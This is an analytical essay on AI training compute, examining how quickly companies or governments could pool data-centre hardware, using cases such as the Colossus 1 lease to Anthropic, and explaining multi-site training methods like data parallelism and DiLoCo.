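In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) supports the claim in his title by comparing two OpenAI models. Lockwood helped design training clusters at Microsoft and now works for VAST, a data-storage company. The first model, evidently GPT-4.5, used the full capability of a huge new Microsoft machine. It came out in February 2025, cost 15 times as much per token as OpenAI's mainstream model, and was gone by July. The second was OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It was much better received, and Lockwood infers that OpenAI trained it on an older, smaller machine.

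That last inference is fairly weak. OpenAI said little about the hardware, so Lockwood relies on the release dates and on the fact that no second giant machine was announced. But several other cases support the same conclusion, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's sub-10²⁶ models. Musk, who controls the largest site in the world, conceded in November 2026 that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5.

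Lockwood attributes the continued construction of giant sites mostly to sunk costs. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin dates from 2023, when GPT-4 had just made scale look like the way forward. Sunk costs explain Fairwater better than Colossus 2, where workers began clearing land the month GPT-4.5 came out. SpaceXAI could have stopped after the first cluster, but it kept expanding, and in August 2026 Epoch AI expected the next phase to add about $22 billion to the site's cost. The record for compute at a single site nearly doubled in the six months after Lockwood wrote, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028.

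Owners also use larger sites for inference, for several smaller training runs at once, or to earn rent, so the size of actual runs is better evidence of whether runs need to be larger. GPT-6 Astra was about twice the size of Grok 4, and the Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model* describes a similar attempt to scale up in China. Lockwood was right that developers could make a great deal of progress without record-sized runs, but some leading developers have since returned to them.

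He also argues that a big machine is useful even for modest models because it trains them faster. A model that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000 if utilisation holds up. The total chip-time is the same, but engineers spend less time watching over the run and find out sooner if the model turns out badly. In data from a couple of dozen production runs, Lockwood saw developers training moderately sized models in hours or days instead of spending weeks or months on enormous ones. A surge could use extra chips in the same way, to finish an ordinary run before anyone had time to react.

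If Lockwood is even partly right, more owners can train a strong model without pooling GPUs. Nesov gives a hypothetical example. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and methods found since then make training three times as efficient, a model of the same quality would now take 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 20,000 H100e running for 100 days, and every operating site in Epoch AI's June data, including Sines, has more than 20,000 H100e.

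## Who could gather the hardware, and how quickly?

A developer that already has a large fleet could switch much of it to a new training run within days. A developer that has to rent needs weeks if a suitable cluster is free, and several months if another tenant must leave first. Governments could try to order owners to cooperate, but at the end of 2025 only the United States had far more hardware on its territory than a single leading lab was using. Volunteer networks that train models over the internet are still far too small to compete with developers or governments.

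A company can gather hardware fastest by redirecting chips it already controls, because that requires no deal. If OpenAI had stopped every experiment at the end of 2025 and put the half of its computing power used for research into one training run, it would have had about 870,000 H100e. At 30% utilisation, those chips could have matched Grok 4's training compute in 11 days without interrupting service to customers. But the chips were in several data centres, and OpenAI would have given up the experiments that make a final run worth doing.

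### A cluster changes hands

The best-documented handover is Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1. In early 2026, Anthropic was so short of computing power that it rationed its service. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold. SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI that February, had computing power to spare. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook told Axios that Colossus 1 had capacity that users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, "never grew into".

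The companies announced on 6 May that Anthropic would have access to all 220,000 GPUs within the month, but it is less certain when Anthropic had full use of the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes, based only on the announcement, that Anthropic had started using it by 1 June. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the share prospectus it filed that June, describes capacity "ramping in May and June" at a reduced fee. The prospectus covers about 325,000 GPUs, because Anthropic had by then also rented part of Colossus 2. The full transfer may have taken up to eight weeks, which is very fast for a site that Epoch AI estimates cost $12.9 billion to build.

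SpaceX could move this fast because it had little of its own work left to move off the site. Musk wrote that he was willing to lease it because SpaceXAI "had already moved training to Colossus 2", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Some users may have lost access to models as a result. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that on the night before the announcement xAI gave two weeks' notice that it would shut down Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models. The timing suggests a connection, although xAI may have been retiring old models anyway.

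The site was meant for Anthropic's customers, so the company raised several usage limits on the day of the announcement. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said the new capacity would go mainly to inference, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. A company can serve users on part of a cluster while it waits for the rest, and it can run many copies of a model without making all the chips work together. A frontier-scale training run would have needed most of the cluster at once, working as one machine.

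On paper, Anthropic could instead have trained a frontier model at Colossus 1, whose 276,000 H100e could match Grok 4's training compute in 35 days at 30% utilisation. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* argues that the site was badly suited to training because it combined three kinds of Nvidia GPU, and links this to a reported utilisation of 11%. At that rate, the same run would take a little over three months. However, Axios gives the 11% figure for all of xAI's chips, and says it is unclear how much of the problem was a lack of demand. xAI had built the site to train Grok 3, and in February 2025 it reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of the GPUs there, so Colossus 1 could plainly handle large training runs, though perhaps not efficiently.

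SpaceX's difficulty may have been with combining sites. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. If so, the largest handover so far happened partly because SpaceX had failed to pool its own hardware.

SpaceX has since repeated the arrangement with smaller customers. In June 2026, Reflection, an open-source AI start-up, obtained immediate access to chips in Colossus 2 for $150 million a month, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Google's deal with SpaceX was slower. It covers about 110,000 GPUs, which SpaceX had to deliver by 30 September. In *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors infer from the payment schedule that SpaceX had not yet installed them when it signed. A contract for uninstalled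 chips can't support a surge until the chips are running.

### How soon could the owner take the chips back?

A company that rents out its accelerators may be able to recall them for its own training run, but the lease may limit how soon. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that its agreements with Anthropic still permit "reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives". Under the June terms, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but after the first three months either side could end the lease with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore have had the chips back about six months after the handover.

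The companies have since changed those terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June prospectus with the one that Anthropic filed in October. By then, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, paying about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. There are now two agreements, and neither side can give the 90 days' notice to cancel before January 2027 for the first or March 2027 for the second. If SpaceX decided in early December 2026 to take back all the chips, it would have to wait about four months for the first group and almost six for the second.

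SpaceX would have to wait out these periods to leave without breaking the contract. It could get the chips sooner if Anthropic agreed to release them, or by breaking the contract and accepting the legal consequences. A landlord also has physical control of the site. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply Anthropic and compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". Companies include many warnings in prospectuses that never come true, but a lab that rents most of its hardware can't be sure of keeping it in a scramble for chips.

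While its lease lasts, Anthropic could probably switch the leased chips to training sooner than SpaceX, their owner, could, because it can change what it runs on them without asking SpaceX to move anyone. For a surge lasting a few months, the list of current users is a better guide to who could gather chips quickly than the list of owners.

### Building a cluster or installing new chips

Colossus 1 was also one of the fastest clusters to be built. xAI brought the first 100,000 GPUs online in 122 days, and Nvidia said training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Training could begin on the first part of the cluster, so xAI did not necessarily install all 100,000 chips in those 19 days. Epoch AI's timeline shows 25,000 H100e running on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September, which is still an increase of about 3,400 a day.

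xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days, according to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*. The two phases add up to 214 days, but the same page gives 276 days from the start of construction to the completed expansion. The 92 days therefore seem to cover the second round of work without the pause before it. Epoch AI dates the 200,000 mark to 17 February 2025, more than five months after the first 100,000 came online.

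SpaceX's prospectus reports an even shorter time for the first cluster of Colossus 2, 91 days, and contrasts it with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the benchmark is for building on bare land, whereas xAI put Colossus 1 inside a former Electrolux factory. xAI also had a ready supply of chips. *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) reported at the time that xAI had taken Nvidia GPUs already delivered to Tesla, another of Musk's companies. So the 122 days are a reasonable estimate for a determined company that already has a building and can get both chips and power. Few companies meet all of those conditions, and the wait for a grid connection alone can be far longer.

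During 2025, CoreWeave cut the time it needs to install new hardware in a finished data centre from about three months to weeks. CoreWeave installs chips routinely, so its figures are probably more typical of a good operator than xAI's 19 days, although the two are not far apart.

Installation speed matters because the chips sold but not yet running probably amount to 10–20 million H100e. An owner could build a large cluster by sending the next few months' deliveries to one site, as long as the site had power, but would have to take whatever chips were arriving.

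### Moving chips that are already running

Relocating installed GPUs is the slowest way to use them, but transport is usually not the slowest step. Colossus 1 held its first H100s in racks of 64, so 100,000 GPUs filled about 1,560 racks. If a lorry carries 10–15 racks, moving them all would take 100–160 loads. A newer rack of 72 Nvidia B300s has the computing power of 180 H100s, so about 560 such racks would match 100,000 H100s.

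The table gives rough times for moving a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The times for preparing a building and reinstalling the chips are based on the Colossus and CoreWeave examples, and the others are guesses that assume a large crew and no shortage of parts.

| Step | Rough time |
|---|---|
| End or transfer the current work and copy the data | Days, or 90 days and more if a tenant is entitled to notice |
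| Prepare the destination's power, cooling and network | Weeks in an equipped hall, 3–4 months in an empty shell, about 2 years on bare land |
| Shut down, disconnect and pack the racks | 1–3 weeks |
| Transport them | Days by road, 1–2 weeks by air between continents |
| Reinstall and reconnect them | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| Test the cluster and replace what broke | 1–3 weeks |

If the destination is ready and no tenant has to leave, the move takes six weeks to five months. Preparation can happen while the chips are still running at the old site, but they can't be used from the third step onwards. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for three months would cost about $430 million in rent at $2 per H100-hour. It would also lose about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training at 30% utilisation, or nine-tenths of the compute used to train Grok 4.

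Anyone who can train on 100,000 chips in their current location should therefore do so. Moving them makes sense only if they are in clusters too small or too poorly connected for training, or if the new owner wants to keep them for years. Chips in small clusters are also the hardest to collect. Gathering 100,000 GPUs from clusters of 500 means going to 200 sites and possibly holding 200 negotiations, whereas a single site has one owner and one set of engineers. A government that wanted a frontier model quickly would do better to take over one large data centre than to collect chips from many small ones.

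### What could the US government order?

Five American companies own most of the world's stock, so the US government could gather a great deal of it by dealing with very few firms. Its main legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept national defence contracts and perform them ahead of other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities under the act. If obeying an order makes a company break other contracts, the act gives it a defence against claims for damages, so a cloud provider could turn away customers at much less legal risk than if it did so without an order. The original act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

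The government's remaining power under the Defense Production Act is to have its orders filled before other customers', and it would still have to pay for the computing power. The president can use the act to control how a material is distributed across the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. Owners could argue in court about whether a training run meets that test. Most of the act is also temporary. The renewal Congress passed in 2018 ran until 30 September 2025, so a president can use these powers only while a later extension is in force.

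With a valid government order and a willing company, taking over one large site would take about as long as a private handover, which is days or weeks. If the company resisted, lawsuits would add time, and so would a lack of help from its staff. Training a frontier model takes engineers who know the cluster and the software, and an order that secures the machines does not guarantee that those engineers will work willingly. Anthropic's prospectus describes the software that assigns its work to different chips and cloud providers as the product of "years of significant investment". A government project would need an existing lab's help or would have to build similar software first.

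A national project could be much larger given more time. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a US project with funding on the scale of the Apollo programme could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. At 30% utilisation, finishing such a run in 100 days would take 39 million H100e, about as many as now operate worldwide. Finishing it in nine months would take 14 million, or half to two-thirds of the number probably operating in the United States. The estimate assumes years of heavy spending on new chips and power, so it shows what a state could do with a long build-up. Over a few months, existing sites and how well they can work together would set the limit.

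### China's computing network

China's government has more direct influence over its companies and has been trying to connect their data centres for years. In 2022, it designated eight national computing hubs under its East Data, West Computing programme, which aims to shift computing from the crowded eastern provinces to places with cheaper land and electricity. Huawei's Horinger site is in one of the hubs. In 2025, the industry ministry followed with a plan to connect public computing centres across the country under common standards by 2028.

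These plans would make a surge easier to organise, because a national system that lists free capacity and can assign jobs to it would remove much of the searching and bargaining. But their main purpose is to match separate jobs with idle machines. A customer in Shanghai can rent a server in Inner Mongolia over a connection far too slow for training one large model across both places, and common standards for listing and billing would not make that connection faster.

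The larger obstacle is the size of China's total stock of accelerators, which only slightly exceeded OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Private companies also hold many of the best chips and are using them to compete with each other.

### Europe's pool

Europe has much less. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, puts its operational capacity at about 123,000 H100e at the beginning of 2026. At 30% utilisation, all of those chips together could match Grok 4's training compute in about 80 days, or complete a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in a little over five months. During either run, European companies and universities would have none of them left for other work.

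Andersson Lipcsey and Negele argue that Europe's clusters are individually too small for frontier work, and that joining them through multi-site training would at least make the combined total usable. They do not present this as a solution to the shortage. They expect pooling to help more with Europe's other two difficulties. Utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one very large one, and a project spread over many countries gives each government a reason to support it. Such a project could also build on EuroHPC, the joint body through which European countries already buy and run supercomputers.

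Much work remains to prepare for the clusters of the next few years. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele want the EU to survey spare grid capacity and cross-border fibre, speed up permits, approve sites in advance and clarify how data-protection rules apply to training data that crosses borders. They expect Europe to have around 3.2 million H100e by 2030, counting confirmed and likely projects, compared with at least 19.4 million in the United States.

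RAND's figure for the United States at the beginning of 2026, roughly 1.4 million H100e, is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's. If 12–16 million H100e were operating worldwide and 72% of them were in the United States, the American total was about 9–12 million, six to eight times RAND's figure. The RAND figure cannot be the whole American stock. OpenAI alone was using more than 1.4 million H100e, most of it probably in the United States. Three sites, the two Colossus data centres and Amazon's New Carlisle campus, together held just over a million, according to Epoch AI.

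The most likely explanation is that the two organisations counted different things. Epoch AI's sales-based totals include chips in ordinary cloud regions and unidentified data centres. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele's forecast adds up confirmed and likely projects, which suggests they worked from a list of known large clusters. Such a list omits many chips in smaller or undisclosed sites, and it can fall out of date when big sites are growing every month.

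The same method would undercount Europe too, so 123,000 is better read as the capacity of Europe's identifiable AI clusters than as that of every accelerator on the continent. If the list misses a similar share of each region's chips, the ratio between the two regions, about 11 to 1, may be more reliable than either number. A count of large clusters is still useful for assessing pooling, since their chips would be the easiest to put into a training run. Many of the missing European chips probably belong to American cloud companies, which would make them harder for European governments to redirect.

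### What would the current users lose?

Almost any surge beyond a lab's own research budget takes chips from someone already using them. Colossus 1 was an exception because its owner had too few users, and spare clusters of that size have become harder to find. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, it could easily rent the chips to someone else "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity".

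The loss is easiest to estimate for a company that rents out its computing power. At full rates, SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic, Google and Reflection bring in about $4.2 billion a month. If it took all of that capacity back for a 100-day run, it would give up nearly $14 billion in rent, before any damages. By November 2026, SpaceX was making more than half its revenue from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Musk had even pushed aside some of the company's own projects, including its image generator, Grok Imagine. SpaceX would have to expect a very good model from a commercial surge to justify taking the rented capacity back.

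A lab that diverts chips from serving its own users loses sales. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, a little over two dollars for each dollar spent. At that average rate, diverting enough chips to repeat Grok 4's run, which cost about $490 million, would sacrifice around $1 billion in sales. A run ten times as large would sacrifice about $10 billion, almost a full quarter's revenue. The loss could be higher, because some of the $5.6 billion paid for research, which brings in no immediate revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that analysts at Mirae Asset Securities assumed three dollars of revenue for every dollar spent on inference.

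On the other hand, a lab would cut its least valuable work first. It could pause experiments, then tighten limits for free users, and only then restrict paying customers. Providers can already do this quickly. Before the Colossus deal, Anthropic capped its subscribers' use and reduced their limits further at peak hours. When it gained capacity, it relaxed those rules in a day, and it could tighten them just as fast. Users would notice slower answers and lower limits before they lost the service.

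The lasting damage would come from losing customers. Businesses that build products on a model need it to work every day, and if it didn't, they could move to a competitor with spare chips. This is a strong reason for a single company not to divert chips from its service to a training run, unless it expects the resulting model to win the customers back. If a government pooled the hardware of every large provider, companies would not have this worry, because customers would have nowhere better to go. But pooling would also disrupt hospitals, banks and public agencies, including the government's own, that rely on the same data centres.

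## Can data centres far apart train one model?

A company or government that took over several data centres would still have to make them work on the same model. Distance alone does not prevent this. If each site holds a full copy of the model, the sites need to exchange results only once per batch of data, and light crosses 1,000 km of fibre in about 5 milliseconds. The harder problem is the amount of data in each exchange, which requires either very fast dedicated links or a training method that exchanges less. Meta has trained on more than 100,000 GPUs across nearby buildings, but Nvidia's test over 1,000 km used only about 3,000.

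### Four ways to divide the work

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to split a training run among GPUs. They differ mainly in how often the GPUs have to communicate.

| Method | What each group of GPUs handles | When the groups communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and part of the batch | Once per batch |
| Pipeline parallelism | A run of consecutive layers | Whenever data moves on to the next group's layers |
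| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts", sub-networks that each process only part of the data | Before and after the experts' work in each layer |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of the calculations inside a layer | After every one or two matrix multiplications |

Developers usually combine several kinds of parallelism. Falcon-180B's developers used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, which took 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs.

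Tensor parallelism is impractical over long distances. A model with 120 layers needs about 480 exchanges per batch, counting two matrix multiplications per layer in each of the forward and backward passes. If the GPUs were 1,000 km apart, each exchange would be delayed by about 5 milliseconds, so they would wait at least 2.4 seconds per batch, and several times that if they processed the batch in smaller pieces. Expert parallelism has a similar problem. Data parallelism would incur the 5-millisecond delay only about once per batch, and a site can hide part of it by starting to send the gradients for the model's last layers while it calculates those for earlier ones.

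Meta divides its largest runs along these lines. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company keeps tensor and expert parallelism within one zone of a building, and uses pipeline parallelism between zones and data parallelism between buildings.

Pipeline parallelism can also work between buildings, and researchers at Microsoft and several universities had earlier recommended it for distant sites. Li and colleagues found that the choice between data and pipeline parallelism depends on the model. Data parallelism worked better for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In a model with many experts, each token uses only a few of them, but data parallelism still requires the sites to exchange gradients for all of them. Pipeline parallelism works better as the number of experts grows, because the sites exchange intermediate results instead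 of every expert's gradients.

### How several sites make one update

Suppose three sites split a batch equally, and their gradients for one weight are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. All three should use the average, 0.5, to update that weight, and they have to average their gradients for every other weight in the model too.

The usual method is a ring exchange. With three sites, each site divides its gradient into three parts and sends one part to the next site, which adds its own values and passes the total on. After two rounds, each site holds the finished total for one part. Two more rounds send the finished totals to every site. The resulting model update is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch, apart from small rounding differences.

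Larger sites can take larger shares of the batch, so all sites finish at about the same time. Sending data both ways around the ring speeds up the exchange further. Each link then carries roughly one copy of the model's gradients in each direction.

### How large can a batch be?

Larger batches mean fewer updates, and therefore fewer exchanges between sites. But a larger batch helps only by making the gradient more accurate, and beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, the extra data adds little. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) explains this in terms of the number of steps a model needs to reach a given loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps until the batch reaches the critical size. After that, the number falls much more slowly, so much of the extra computing power is wasted.

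The critical batch size grows with the amount of training data. Epoch AI takes from *Power Lines* (2025) that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) reports nearly the same rate:

critical batch size = 17.75 × (training tokens)^0.47

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) derives the same square-root rule by assuming that the critical size also grows during training.

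The estimates agree on how fast the critical batch size grows but not on how large it is. For a run on 2,000 trillion tokens, Epoch AI extrapolates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from *Power Lines*, whereas the formula above gives about 280 million. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches were 63 million tokens, so both figures are well beyond known practice. Better evidence is expensive. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that the cost of experiments has severely limited research on the related question of which batch size gives the best final model.

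### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example

Epoch AI used the 1.1-billion-token batch to test whether a very large run could be spread across the eastern United States. It chose 23 gas power plants, each with 300–800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre beside each plant, with a 4,800 km ring of fibre connecting them. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and hold 3.7 million of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. That is about 9.3 million H100e, or six times the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026.

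At 30% utilisation, the sites could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the training compute of Grok 4, in about 100 days. Epoch AI considered a hypothetical model with 72 trillion weights, with 4 trillion active for each token, and asked whether the sites could exchange gradients without lengthening the run by more than 5%.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
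| Time per batch | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Time allowed for the exchange | About 5% of the time per batch | 250 milliseconds |
| Travel time around the ring | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 24 milliseconds |
| Data to send | 72 trillion weights × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
| Time to send it | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second | 190 milliseconds |

Sending the data and waiting for it to arrive takes about 220 milliseconds in total, which is within the limit. The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost about $410 million. Around $290 million of that would go on fibre, mostly on burying it, and $120 million on switches. By comparison, the data centres would cost about $90 billion and the racks of GPUs about $150 billion more.

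The result holds fairly well with smaller batches. A batch of 280 million tokens would take only 1.2 seconds, so the same exchange could lengthen training by as much as 18%. A 100-day run would then take up to 118 days, which would be expensive but still possible.

However, the 23 data centres and the ring in this example would all have to be built. Epoch AI asked whether a shortage of power at any one place would stop developers from scaling up, and concluded that it probably would not. It still expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get the power, because a spread-out network adds engineering work, points of failure and permits in several states. Someone pooling data centres at short notice would need to use existing fibre.

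### What could existing links carry?

A run closer to today's largest would need much less capacity. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion weights and uses 288 billion of them for each token. If a developer trained a model of that shape with as much compute as Grok 4's training used, the run would cover about 290 trillion tokens, since training takes about six operations per active weight per token. To finish in 100 days, the sites would have to complete a batch every 3 to 13 seconds, depending on which estimate of the critical batch size is right.

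The gradients would total 32 terabits at 16 bits per weight. The next table shows how long they would take to send over different links, excluding the signal's travel time.

| Link | Capacity | Time to send 32 terabits |
|---|---|---|
| Business internet connection | 10 gigabits per second | 53 minutes |
| One optical channel | 800 gigabits per second | 40 seconds |
| One pair of fibres with 64 such channels | 51 terabits per second | 0.6 seconds |
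| Epoch AI's proposed ring | 6 petabits per second | 5 milliseconds |

Ordinary business internet is far too slow, but a single pair of fibres with modern equipment at each end would lengthen the training run by only about 5–19%, and four pairs by 1–5%. Sending data between sites while the GPUs keep calculating would reduce the delay further. A surge on existing sites would therefore need only a small fraction of the roughly 120 pairs in Epoch AI's proposed ring.

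The owner would therefore need a few unused fibre pairs along the whole route, plus the equipment to use them. Where unused fibre runs between the sites, much of the remaining work is installing that equipment. Elsewhere, someone has to dig to lay new fibre, which requires permits and probably takes many months.

Microsoft is further ahead than most because it already owned some of the fibre it used to connect its sites. Scott Guthrie, who heads its cloud business, said in 2025 that the company's AI network could carry up to 400 terabits per second. If all of that capacity were available between two sites, the Behemoth-sized gradients would take less than a tenth of a second to send. The gradients in the 10-gigawatt example would take almost three seconds, more than half the time each batch takes.

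Other companies can buy equipment for the same purpose. CRN's *Nvidia* reports that Nvidia's Spectrum-XGS system adjusts the network to the distance between data centres, and that CoreWeave was among its first customers. But a cloud company can connect only its own sites this way, and no two of the five largest sites in late 2026 have the same operator.

### What companies have already done

Google trained Gemini 2.5 with data parallelism across several data-centre buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 2 to 20 pods of 8,960 TPUs, or about 8,000 to 83,000 H100e, in two to four buildings, possibly all on one campus in Ohio. OpenAI has said it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster.

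Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, then used more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings for Llama 4. Li and colleagues say that runs across buildings have since worked well, with high utilisation. The links between buildings can carry only an eighth to a third as much data as the machines could send at full speed. However, Meta uses data parallelism between buildings, so only 11% of the traffic has to cross those links. Signals between buildings almost always arrive within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building.

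These buildings are fairly close together. Meta now wants to train with millions of GPUs and expects to need regions more than 200 km apart, where delays could reach several milliseconds. The company built a test system with H100s and spools of fibre up to 500 km long. Li and colleagues wrote software that chooses how to divide the work and configure the network. In tests and simulations, training ran up to 65% faster with it than with Meta's production settings. A newly pooled set of sites might therefore train much more slowly until engineers found the right settings.

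Nvidia's test is the most relevant to pooling because it used existing data centres. Nvidia first trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs at an Oracle data centre in Chicago. It then split the same number of GPUs between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel between the sites and back, yet training ran at over 96% of its original speed, and utilisation fell only from 51% to 49%.

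Nvidia achieved this by adding up gradients within each site before sending anything between sites. Each GPU handled part of the local total, exchanged that part with its counterpart at the other site, and then shared the result within its own site. The software also sent the data in chunks while the GPUs kept calculating.

The test shows that 1,000 km is not too far, but it used only a few per cent of the GPUs in a frontier-scale run. With 100,000 GPUs, each batch would take much less time unless the developer also made it larger, so there would be less time to complete the exchange while the GPUs were still computing. The announcement doesn't give the capacity of the link, so it is hard to tell how unusual the connection was.

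SpaceX reportedly had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to two campuses more than 10 miles away. If the report is right, the main cause was probably link capacity, equipment or software rather than distance, because a signal crosses 10 miles of fibre in about 80 microseconds, which is close to the delay that Meta handles routinely. Any of these problems could also delay a hurried attempt to pool data centres.

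### Exchanging results less often

Sites without a fast link can exchange results less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model, called a replica, as follows:

1. All M replicas start with the same weights, θ_old.
2. Each replica trains on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. H is often between 30 and 500.
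3. Each site subtracts its new weights, θ_m, from the old ones. The sites then average these differences.
4. A second optimiser, called the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared weights.
5. Every site starts again from the new shared weights, θ_new.

In symbols, the outer update is:

Δ = [(θ_old − θ_1) + (θ_old − θ_2) + … + (θ_old − θ_M)] ÷ M

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

For example, suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.80. The differences are 0.10 and 0.20, so their average, Δ, is 0.15. Subtracting all of Δ from the starting weight gives 0.85, the plain average of the two new weights. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward, because this produces better models than plain averaging.

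If the sites exchange results every 100 steps instead of every step, total traffic falls a hundredfold. But they still have to send the whole model at once, and the GPUs wait while they do. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) presents three changes to fix this.

First, the sites exchange a few layers at a time on a rotating schedule. They still exchange each layer only about once every 100 steps, but no single exchange is very large. Second, the GPUs keep training while the data travels. When the combined layers arrive, each site blends them with the versions it has been training. Third, the sites round each number they send to 4 bits.

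The table shows how each change affects the link capacity needed to keep the GPUs calculating 95% of the time. The figures come from the team's simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, with H set to 100 and 4.9 seconds of calculation per step.

| Method | Gigabits per second |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 391 |
| DiLoCo | 49 |
| DiLoCo, a few layers at a time | 11 |
| The same, while training continues | 5.2 |
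| The same, with 4-bit numbers | 1.1 |

Douillard and colleagues also tested the full method by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with two replicas. The replicas exchanged 11 terabytes of data, compared with 4,418 terabytes for data parallelism, a 400-fold reduction. Both methods reached a final loss of 2.45. The team calculated that, over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, data parallelism would have taken 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo less than nine hours.

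A 400-fold reduction would cut the data exchanged in the Behemoth-sized run from 32 terabits per step to an average of 80 gigabits. With a step every 3 to 13 seconds, a connection of roughly 6–24 gigabits per second could carry that, so no one would have to lay new fibre. Overlapping the exchange with training helps less on very slow links. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that at 100 megabits per second, GPUs spent 36% of their time calculating whether or not the two overlapped.

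### What is lost as sites multiply

Unlike data parallelism, DiLoCo changes what the model learns, because the replicas' weights diverge between exchanges. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by training models of many sizes with both methods. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was with DiLoCo than with data parallelism when the replicas exchanged every 30 steps. Lower loss is better.

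| Model size (parameters) | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not trained |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not trained |

With two replicas, the larger models performed slightly better than with data parallelism, so pooling two big sites this way might not reduce quality. Using more replicas raised the loss. Even small percentage increases matter, because loss falls very slowly as developers add computing power. On the curve Charles and colleagues fitted, reducing the loss by 1% takes about 23% more computing power.

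Epoch AI used these results to estimate that a developer using eight replicas instead of one would need about 1.5 times as much computing power to get the same model. If the trend continued, 10,000 replicas would need about 6 times as much. By the same calculation, five sites would need about 1.4 times as much and 23 sites about 1.8 times.

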